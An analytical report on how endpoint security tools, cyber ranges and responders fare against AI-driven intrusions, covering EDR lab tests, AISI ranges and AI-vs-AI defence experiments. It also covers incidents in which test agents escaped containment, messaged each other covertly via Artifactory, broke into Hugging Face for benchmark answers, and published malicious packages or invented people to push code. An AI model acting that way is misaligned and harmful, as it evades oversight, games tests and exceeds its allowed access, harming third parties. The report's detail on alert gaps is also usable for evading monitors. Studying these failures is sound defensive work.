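Security tools seem to fail repeatedly in breach reports, yet Picus found that they prevented 69% of simulated attacks. Both can be accurate, because breach reports leave out most blocked attacks.

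An ordinary network is probably better defended than the ones in breach reports and worse defended than those of companies that pay for simulations. CISA's tests are the closest evidence of how large organisations handle alerts, since they include both a team that responded within minutes and others that did not respond at all. They are much weaker evidence about small companies. A firm with 50 employees and no security staff misses alerts because nobody has the job of reading them, not because the queue is long.

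## What laboratory tests and AI cyber ranges show

Researchers control every setting in a laboratory, so they can measure what a security tool does when it is properly installed and switched on. Even then, tests of commercial products have found large gaps. AI cyber ranges are also laboratories, but their designers have often left out the security tools, the people who respond to them, or both.

### Tests of commercial products

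For *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021), Karantzas and Patsakis made four malicious files of the kind that arrive by phishing email and opened them on machines running commercial endpoint products. They describe the study as a test of eleven EDR products, but the revised version gives results for 112 attacks, which works out to four on each of 28 products. Five of those products were endpoint protection packages without EDR. More than half of the attacks succeeded, and most of the successful ones raised no alert. Only a handful of products detected all four files.

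Poor configuration doesn't explain much of this. The researchers switched on every option in McAfee's endpoint package except one, which would have stopped employees running programs from folders such as the desktop. They put Microsoft Defender in block mode with tamper protection on. Engineers from several vendors helped with the setup. Even so, one of Symantec's products detected three of the four files without stopping any of them.

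At first, three of the four files ran without an alert from SentinelOne, although the researchers had enabled the features they needed. The product blocked all three with the addition of some newer features that were still in test mode and required custom configuration.

These results are five years old and a poor guide to how the same products would perform today. Microsoft updated Defender during the study. In the first round, one of four files ran without an alert and another ran despite triggering one. After the update, Defender blocked three of the same four files and detected the fourth without blocking it. When the researchers changed the files but kept the techniques, one file again ran undetected and another ran for about 15 minutes before Defender stopped it. The researchers had also designed the attacks to keep the severity of any alert low, and no analyst was watching.

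A product may also have no rule for what the intruder does. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared rule sets from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as they stood in October 2022. The 48% to 55% coverage given in the first section counts every rule. When they left out rules rated low or medium risk, coverage fell to 25% or 26%. A security team that has time only for high-risk alerts therefore gets about half the coverage its product offers. At the water utility in CISA's 2026 test, the alerts that led the analysts to the testers were medium-severity.

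Vendors could not close all of this gap by writing more rules. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques in the catalogue. Some of these techniques take place where an endpoint agent can't observe them, such as on social media. Others look so much like ordinary work that a rule would mostly raise false alarms, and others can't be detected without knowledge of the customer's own network. Coverage was also uneven. All three products had rules for 11 of the 13 techniques for gaining higher privileges, but for only 2 of the 9 techniques for moving to another machine.

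MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, also runs yearly tests of vendors' products against imitations of known intruder groups. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed the results in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. According to Prinos and Brush, they concluded that products raise separate alerts for each step of an attack, and that one suspicious step is too little evidence to trigger a response. Vendors change their settings to improve their scores, and the public results omit these changes, so an ordinary customer can't copy the configuration behind a good score.

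### Twenty attacks on eight machines

Prinos and Brush studied only one product, Microsoft Defender XDR, but compared its records with the attacker's own log. They ran their tests over nine days in May 2026, on seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. NodeZero, an automated attack program that their employer sells, attacked the network 20 times. Between attacks, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a smaller security language model from Cisco received the results and chose which Defender policies to change.

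The researchers arranged the trials in four pairs. Both models in a pair started from the same baseline attack, with no policies active. The table shows the share of events that Defender detected and then the share it prevented.

| Pair | Baseline attack | Last attack, Claude's settings | Last attack, Cisco model's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% / 2.6% | 100% / 0.8% | 86.1% / 15.4% |
| 2 | 100% / 0% | 89.7% / 10.3% | 100% / 0% |
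| 3 | 96.0% / 2.9% | 97.7% / 2.3% | 95.9% / 2.9% |
| 4 | 95.7% / 3.2% | 97.8% / 2.2% | 99.2% / 3.8% |

These events are not the attacker's actions, so they don't show that Defender noticed nearly everything the attacker did and stopped nearly none of it. The four baseline attacks produced 9,880 events, while NodeZero recorded only about 2,388 actions in all 20 attacks. Most of the events must be Defender's own records, or the same action counted again for each record that matched it. An event that starts from a Defender record counts as detected almost by definition, so the high detection rate is weak evidence of how many of the attacker's steps Defender missed.

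Logs from NodeZero, the attacker, give some support to the low prevention rate. They show only 15 actions, or 0.6%, in which its program reached a machine and something then stopped it from running. Actions can also fail in other ways, so the full prevention rate may be higher.

The rate was low partly because no trial ended with more than three of the 26 available policies active. In six of the eight trials, the model chose the same three.

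One of those three was the LSASS rule from the first section's example. Across the eight trials, NodeZero took 370 actions to steal credentials, and the rule fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows activity. A second rule, against commands sent from another machine, did better. It fired 47 times, many of them on processes that NodeZero had started, compared with 66 matching attacker actions. Both rules may have caught more, because Microsoft reports repeated events from the same process only once an hour.

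After the baseline attacks, Defender's automated response layer, which acts without an analyst, made 4,707 of the 4,758 blocks, or about 99%. But it contained essentially only one user account, the one NodeZero had first used to get in. NodeZero also used several other accounts, including administrators', which Defender did not contain. A high block count can therefore overstate how much a defence did to stop an intruder.

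### How the researchers' choices affected realism

The automated layer's response also varied between baseline attacks. It took 111 containment actions on 18 May and 991 two days later, on the same network with the same settings.

Alerts left over from earlier attacks were probably part of the reason. In the first trials, these alerts led Defender to rate the machines as high-risk. It then contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero so early that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. After the second pair of trials, the researchers began a full clean-up between attacks, in which they closed the old alerts, released isolated machines and reset the risk ratings. Defender took only 2 containment actions in the next baseline attack and 71 in the one after that.

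Defender was still inconsistent after the clean-up. In the fourth pair of trials, it took 34 containment actions against the last attack in one trial and 924 against the last attack in the other. New types of containment had appeared during the nine days, so Microsoft may have changed the product. Someone who ran a single attack could have concluded that the automated layer was very active or nearly idle, depending on the day.

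The researchers treated an attack that Defender stopped at once as a failed experiment, but a company would consider it a success. A clean slate is a fair model of an intruder's first visit to a quiet network but a poor one of an intruder who comes back, as happened to the company in the Sophos report that suffered three breaches. In a real network, old alerts go away only if someone closes them, which Mandiant says overloaded teams sometimes do in bulk.

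The researchers also switched off Defender's cloud protection, which sends suspicious files and data to Microsoft for checking. Microsoft updates that service continually, and those updates might have changed the results during the policy tests. Switching it off made the comparison cleaner but the defence weaker than the product in normal use. The researchers left out EDR block mode because they had no automatic way to turn it on. They also couldn't use Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because their virtual machines did not meet its hardware requirements.

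These choices weakened the defence, but others strengthened it. The automated layer stayed at its default of full automation, which a cautious administrator might turn down. Nobody was using the machines, so the attack had little everyday activity to blend into. The prevention rates are therefore a poor estimate for either a typical company or a well-defended one. The study is more useful as a warning that a commercial product in a range may change its behaviour between tests.

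### AISI's ranges without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, avoided this difficulty in its earlier ranges by leaving the defences out. It had wanted to include them since at least 2025, when Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* described an approach with defensive tools and realistic network layouts. But in July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for alerts as features its ranges lacked.

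Each omission makes the task easier. Without defensive tools, nothing blocks or records the model's actions. Without defenders, the model can work until its budget runs out, and nobody isolates the machine it is working from. If alerts carry no penalty, a model that tries thousands of passwords scores as well as one that works quietly, so even a model that could work quietly has no reason to.

The best known of these ranges is The Last Ones, which imitates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems"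 once it had access to the network. AISI said it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems.

Models that anyone can download were not far behind. On this range, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. A maximum-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with the Claude model. The range results are weaker evidence than AISI's larger set of short tasks because they come from only a few ranges. It is also hard to tell from the scores whether a model stopped because it couldn't carry out the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

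### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls. Its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network that AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network represents a fictional research company that manages its office, administrative and research accounts in three separate systems. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the range has automated endpoint protection. Each model started on an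 outside Linux machine with no password for the company's accounts. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research system's main administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in that system.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
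| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved none | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the headline is presumably the time of an especially fast run. All 12 runs succeeded, which is strong evidence about this network, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

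AISI says the models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not observed this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy has defensive tools, which fill one of the three gaps that AISI had listed in July. But it has no security operations team and no incident response, by people or by AI. The chance of a timely response, *r* in the first section's formula, is therefore zero, so an alert that doesn't block anything makes no difference to the AI model.

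A response team could matter a lot in an attack that takes 15 hours. Suppose the model's work raised five alerts early enough to matter, and analysts had an independent one-in-four chance of responding to each in time, about the rate at which Capita's team met its target. The analysts would then catch the model in about 76% of runs. If the endpoint protection raised no alerts, they would catch it in none. We can't learn which of these is closer to the truth from a range without responders.

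The range also had Credential Guard and related protections turned off because they did not work well with the virtualization software. Prinos and Brush had to leave out Credential Guard for a similar reason, so virtual ranges may often lack a protection that real computers can have. Zero Energy's machines also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, though many real companies are slow to update too.

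The most interesting weakness was an accidental misconfiguration of the range's router, which let a model disguise its connections as internal traffic and reach the protected services directly. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, so the error gave them a better starting position than planned. Specialists who set out to build a hardened network, with outside experts reviewing the design, still made the kind of error that intruders look for in real networks.

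Zorz lists further differences that are harder to interpret. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A model in the range therefore can't trick an employee or use a forgotten server, although real intruders often can. But a company that relies on cloud services may have monitoring there that the range lacks.

OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were disabled for the tests, so ordinary users should not expect the same results from the public versions. Other restrictions, such as limits on internet access, can make a range harder than a real attack, in which an intruder can download tools and look things up freely. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access that AISI introduced after an incident led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests.

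### Breaking in and staying hidden

Another outside test suggests that skill at attacking and skill at hiding can improve at different rates. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
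| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Of these two models, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better at evasion, so evasion probably doesn't explain the difference. Zero Energy had no one to hide from, although the models did have to get past its endpoint protection. The gap between them might be smaller against a team that responds to its alerts. However, short tasks may not capture how well a model avoids notice over a whole intrusion, and a model that finishes sooner gives defenders less time to notice it.

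Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This may not contradict the AISI result, because the two groups built different targets and "hardened" has no standard definition. An attacker may find a route through the connections between machines in a network with strong controls, but find none into a single hardened program.

### AI agents on both sides

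In some ranges, a second AI agent defends the network. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 such experiments in two ranges. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-backed groups. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. The defender had a 30-minute head start to change passwords and adjust firewalls. It then monitored alerts and could block addresses and lock accounts. The attacker had about five and a half hours.

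Both networks used open-source monitoring tools. Prinos and Brush point out that such tools follow the rules their operators set and lack the automated response built into commercial products. Stopping the attacker therefore depended much more on the AI defender than it would have with Microsoft Defender installed.

The first network imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, and all ten experiments on it ended in compromise. The second was a military exercise with about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency, and all ten experiments on it ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone determined the outcome, regardless of the choice of defender or the group being imitated.

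The choice of defender did affect how much damage the attacker did. On the company network, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines (range 2 to 8) when Opus 4.6 was defending, and 9.8 (range 6 to 12) against alias2-mini. In two of the experiments, Opus 4.6 kept the attacker away from the most powerful accounts by changing the account passwords early. At a real company, this could limit the loss to a few machines instead of all of them.

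The clean split between the two networks also depends on how the researchers classified the results. They counted an experiment as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the whole Windows network or took over at least three machines. In one experiment on the company network, the attacker took over only two firewalls, but the researchers counted it as a compromise. In one experiment on the military network, the attacker also took over two machines after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers counted it as a marginal defence. The labels make these two cases look more different than they were, but the difference between the networks is still large.

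The two networks differed in passwords as well as layout, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. The company network had unchanged passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, and some of its services shared passwords. The military network separated its parts much more strictly, and the attacker did not get through despite tens of thousands of password guesses.

The ten military results are also weak evidence that AI defenders work. In earlier research on the same ranges, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over all of the company network and about 48 hours to take over all of the military one. An attacker with five and a half hours would probably have failed to take over much of the military network even if nobody had defended it. In one military experiment, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and the defender never detected it, but the attacker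 still didn't get in. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. However, the earlier attacker had several sessions and eventually found a way through.

### How the AI defenders failed

The AI defenders made the kinds of mistakes that human administrators make. In 8 of the 10 company experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the tool defenders used to manage their endpoint agents, and used it to control the machines it was supposed to protect. Defenders had often left its original password unchanged. In one experiment, the attacker used this method to control the entire network within 84 minutes, and the defender never detected it. An endpoint agent can therefore be installed, running and up to date while an attacker controls it.

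Some defenders did harm while trying to make the network safer. One ran a script meant to secure the Windows workstations, but the script left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. Another locked itself out of machines it was defending. A third detected the attacker within 21 minutes, but its overly strict changes caused five incidents. Companies leave rules in detect-only mode because they fear this kind of disruption.

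The defenders detected the attacker in 17 of the 20 experiments, taking between 8 minutes and more than two hours. They most often detected it by its network scans and repeated wrong passwords, so an attacker that avoided these methods might have stayed hidden for longer. The researchers instructed the attacker to imitate each group's known methods, but it began with the same scans and password guesses whichever group it was imitating.

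### The settings in each test

The tests differ so much in their defences that their success rates are hard to compare.

| Test | Endpoint tools | Who responded to alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karantzas and Patsakis | Commercial products, mostly with strong settings | Nobody | More than half of the attacks succeeded |
| Prinos and Brush | Microsoft Defender with few policies active and cloud protection off | The product's automated layer | 0% to 15% of events prevented |
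| The Last Ones | None | Nobody | Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish |
| Zero Energy | Automated endpoint protection | Nobody | Two models solved every completed run |
| Balassone and colleagues, company network | Open-source monitoring | An AI defender | 10 of 10 compromised |
| Balassone and colleagues, military network | Open-source monitoring | An AI defender | 10 of 10 defended or stalemated |

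None of these tests combined a commercial endpoint product in block mode with a person or AI agent who answered its alerts. CISA's test of a water utility came closer, because the utility's analysts acted on the EDR's alerts within minutes. After the Mythos Preview test in April, AISI said it wanted to build ranges with both endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but still lacks real-time incident response.

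## What defences AI-driven intrusions have met

AI agents have also broken into real organisations, whose defences were not built for a test. Only a few cases are well documented, and most were accidents in which a model under test attacked systems outside the test. The victims and the AI companies have described which alarms went off and how people responded, but they have published much less about how the security tools were configured.

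### Before July 2026

Sophos and Mandiant saw little or no sign in their 2025 cases that AI itself caused breaches. They may have missed AI's role in some cases, because responders mostly see the commands an intruder ran, and a command can look the same whether a person or a program chose it.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that its Claude model had largely carried out. Anthropic itself detected the campaign through suspicious use of Claude. A company can detect intrusions this way only when the intruder uses a model it hosts, not when the intruder downloads a model and runs it privately.

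Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes another deliberate case, which the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. Sysdig called the intrusion "AI-agent-led" from the moment the attacker had broken in. Less than an hour after the break-in, the intruder was copying data out of a database. Capita's security team responded to only about a quarter of its high-priority alerts within an hour, so it would usually have been too late to prevent this.

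### Hugging Face's weekend

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires models to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and ran the models in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the benchmark's answers, which they guessed might be stored there.

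Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the Hugging Face breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents were involved.

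Hugging Face published its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, in which the company says it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July.

That number covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't measure how many actions Hugging Face's security tools could have detected. The investigators reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and matched them with the company's own logs. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that about 4,900 of the actions took place on the first two days, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. About 7,700 took place on Saturday 11 July alone.

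OpenAI later published a technical report with exact times for the break-in:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A production server first gives the agents internal data |
| Saturday, 05:04 | The agents share stolen Hugging Face credentials with one another |
| Saturday, 16:07 | The agents first run their own commands on a production server |
| Within 13 hours of running commands | They have administrator-level access to several clusters, or groups of servers |

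The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The agents had been in production for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face's security tools detected the AI-driven attack. According to noze, several layers of security produced signals, including the SIEM and a system that analyses running programs, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been and nobody connected them during the attack. In *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Kaspersky interprets the same timeline a little differently, saying that the software that correlates signals did detect the attack but failed to get anyone's attention.

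Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), supports part of Kaspersky's version. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and it says that correlating those signals flagged the compromise. So the correlation probably worked in the end, but too late or with too low a rating to bring someone in on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

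### Blocked attempts that nobody investigated

Kaspersky reports that Hugging Face's defences also blocked numerous attempts by the agents, over several days, to make the company's servers send requests on their behalf. Nobody followed up on the blocked attempts, and the agents kept trying until they succeeded. Kaspersky says that SIEMs often file such attempts as informational, so staff routinely ignore them.

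The formula in the first section would count each of these blocks as a stopped action. But the agents could retry with almost no effort, so a block that nobody investigated only delayed them. Block mode is more useful when a run of blocked attempts also triggers an alert, and Kaspersky recommends raising the priority automatically when the number of such events rises sharply.

In extracts from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that most of the attacker's actions achieved nothing and that the noise from thousands of failures hid the path that worked. Kaspersky thinks the noise can also help defenders, since legitimate software rarely produces hundreds of failed logins in ten minutes.

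The agents took about 12,700 actions from 11 to 13 July, which gave the defenders many chances to notice them, but such chances are not independent. If the alerting rules give every signal of a certain type a low severity, the thousandth signal is no more likely to page someone than the first. If the chances had been independent, even a 1 in 10,000 chance per action of leading an analyst to the agents would have given the analysts a 72% chance of catching them.

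The agents were not unusually fast compared with human intruders. They took up to 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to controlling several clusters. Capita's intruder gained a powerful administrator account in about a third of that time, though the two networks were very different. An analyst who responded to an alert by Saturday evening could still have limited the damage.

That analyst would have had to do more than isolate one server, because the agents had shared the stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first leak. The credentials would have kept working from elsewhere until somebody replaced them.

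### Ordinary weaknesses

Hugging Face lists unsafe processing of datasets, overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses in its network, and says a capable human attacker could have found and exploited them too. This makes it hard to accept the word "hardened" in OpenAI's conclusion that autonomous agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments".

An endpoint agent would not have fixed any of these weaknesses. According to noze, one shared account had administrator rights across several clusters because of a setup error. Kaspersky says servers processed outsiders' datasets without a sandbox to isolate them from the rest of the network. Kaspersky also says one key enrolled 181 devices without raising an alert, whereas noze says the agents used the key to reach 181 devices that were already enrolled. An alert on the key would have been useful in either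 case.

Some restrictions held. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, obtained a production server's temporary credentials and tried to read the secrets stored in the cluster, but failed because the server's account didn't have permission. Agents running on the other model, an unreleased research model, got further by different routes.

Hugging Face had also kept its logs, unlike many of the organisations in the Sophos reports. But the agents had disguised their data, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the data. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this analysis, but their safeguards stopped them from processing real attack commands. It then ran the downloadable model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days.

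### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents, because they had been misbehaving in its research network for weeks. Much of the misbehaviour involved Artifactory, a program that let agents install software without going online. The agents also used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
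| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning | Traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory | Found that agents had administrator control, took the system offline and rebuilt it |
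| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights | Stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's responders read the June alert, unlike the HSE and the US federal agency in CISA's report, which left alerts unread. They identified the correct source but let the activity continue. This mistake is easy to make when the source is a hacking test, because a model that scans a network appears to be doing its job. The alert therefore probably caused less concern than the same alert from an employee's laptop would have.

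OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July. It removed the shared password the agents had used, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and reported the flaw to its developer. The first few attempts to get out through the rebuilt system failed. But OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet again. Staff had closed particular routes, while agents with the same aim kept looking for others. The incident response leaders also did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

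On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent bypassed them through Artifactory. The next alert that OpenAI describes came ten days later. By then, Hugging Face had expelled the agents and announced the breach. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer wanting to know whether the breach had affected its own data.

When OpenAI's responders cleaned up on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. Despite its weekend lapse, Hugging Face removed the agents from its production systems considerably sooner than OpenAI stopped them in its research network. The intrusion was arguably harder for OpenAI to detect, since it was deliberately running hacking tests on that network, but responding was easier because OpenAI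 could turn the agents off.

OpenAI now monitors models' written reasoning in many more of its tests. It says this monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and a page does not help if the responder decides the test can continue. A new rule addresses the second problem by requiring staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

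No victim could use this defence, because only the organisation running a model can read its reasoning. OpenAI's agents also used other companies' services, and Fortune (2026) reports that they broke into four accounts across four services. One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

### Three organisations that Claude entered

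OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. The models were looking for a piece of secret information on a fictional network, and they mostly took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise.

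The intrusions needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from that company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had also missed them until it searched for them, though the earliest dated from April. It says that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

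This sample has only two intrusions, but unlike the responders' case collections, it does not exclude those that victims never noticed, because Anthropic started from the attacker's records. Neither victim noticed the intrusion, which suggests only that detection is far from certain. Even if 78% of organisations would notice such an intrusion, there would be a 5% chance that two picked at random would both miss it.

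The 141,006 runs don't measure how well organisations defend themselves either, because in most of them Claude presumably never attacked a real system.

In another of the incidents, an unreleased Claude model could not reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application. An intruder that searches this widely, like a ransomware crew that tries hundreds of companies, will tend to end up at a poorly defended one. This intrusion ended because the model identified the target as real and stopped.

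### An hour on the Python registry

The third incident includes one of the better examples of a working defence. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour.

In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. At that rate, there would have been about 360 downloads in a day, though the total would probably have been lower because automated scanners tend to fetch new packages soon after they appear.

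One of the 15 was a scanner that a security company used to check packages for malware. It ran the package without enough isolation, which let Claude steal the company's credentials and use them to reach more of its systems. The scanner was installed and working, but it gave the intruder a way in, much as the defenders' management tool did in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues.

PyPI's response was fast and needed no analyst, but it came too late for that company. Removing the package also could not undo the theft of credentials.

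### AISI's three days and one hour

AISI had a similar incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented it.

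On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

That response is about as good as any in this section, but the activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI says its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the test, which it is now introducing, could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

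Another organisation's defences helped trigger the alert. The agent had switched to Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. The restrictions did not stop the agent, but they led it to use Tor traffic, which AISI was watching for. The blocked attempts at Hugging Face also left signs, but nobody was following them up.

AISI's hour is not a good estimate of how fast a victim could respond, because AISI controlled the machines the agents were running on and could shut them down. An ordinary company would have to find every account and server the attacker had reached, and the attacker could still come back.

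### What the accounts leave out

No account credits an endpoint agent with ending any of these intrusions. People or automated systems ended most of them by other means:

| Intrusion | Known duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 2.5 days in production | Its security team cut off network access |
| OpenAI's research network | 11 days from renewed internet access to the decisive alert | OpenAI stopped the tests |
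| Company with the fictional target's name | Not given | No defence reported |
| Malicious Python package | About an hour on the registry | PyPI removed it automatically |
| Company that Claude found by scanning | Not given | The model stopped by itself |
| AISI's agents | Up to 3 days | AISI shut them down |

The published accounts do not specify which endpoint agents were running, on which machines or in which mode, so we cannot conclude from this that endpoint agents failed. The system that analysed running programs at Hugging Face could have been in detect-only mode, in which case block mode might have stopped the AI agents' first commands on Saturday afternoon. It could also have been in block mode but had no rule for those commands.

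OpenAI does not name the monitoring tool that raised its alerts. The company is now adding sensors to the machines in its research network, so its coverage there was presumably incomplete before, but it gives no figure for that coverage. It also hired CrowdStrike to help with the investigation, but this does not show that CrowdStrike's endpoint agent was running during the intrusion. Anthropic gives no details of the security tools at the three organisations, apart from the scanner that ran the malicious package.

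These cases were accidental, so they are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. OpenAI's agents were seeking the answers to a test, whereas a ransomware crew would have revealed itself by encrypting files and a spy might have worked more quietly. The models also ran without the safeguards applied to public versions, so the cases better represent an intruder with an unrestricted model than one with an ordinary account.

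These companies are describing their own failures and have reason to present them favourably. Anthropic, for instance, stresses that its models used an open internet connection, while OpenAI's broke out through an unknown flaw. This bias is less of a concern for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the victim and OpenAI investigated separately and found the same stolen credentials.

The AI companies have records of failed attacks, which incident responders usually lack. Anthropic's account does not explain what happened at the other targets its model scanned, and OpenAI mentions unsuccessful attempts without listing the defences that stopped them. If the companies published what their agents tried against each real system and what blocked them, outsiders could begin to estimate how often ordinary defences stop an AI agent.

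## Whether a fully configured range overstates real defences

An AI agent that fails in a fully configured range has failed against working endpoint agents, rules in block mode and someone who acts on every alert. Evidence from breaches and red team tests gives good reason to doubt that most real networks have defences about as good as these, so the agent's failure in the range may not mean that most real networks would stop it too.

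An AI agent that can break into a well-defended network can probably also break into a similar one with half of its protection missing. The exception is that a security tool can sometimes provide the way in, as a malware scanner did for Claude at a security company. But if an agent fails to break into a well-defended network, we learn little about whether it could break into a weaker one.

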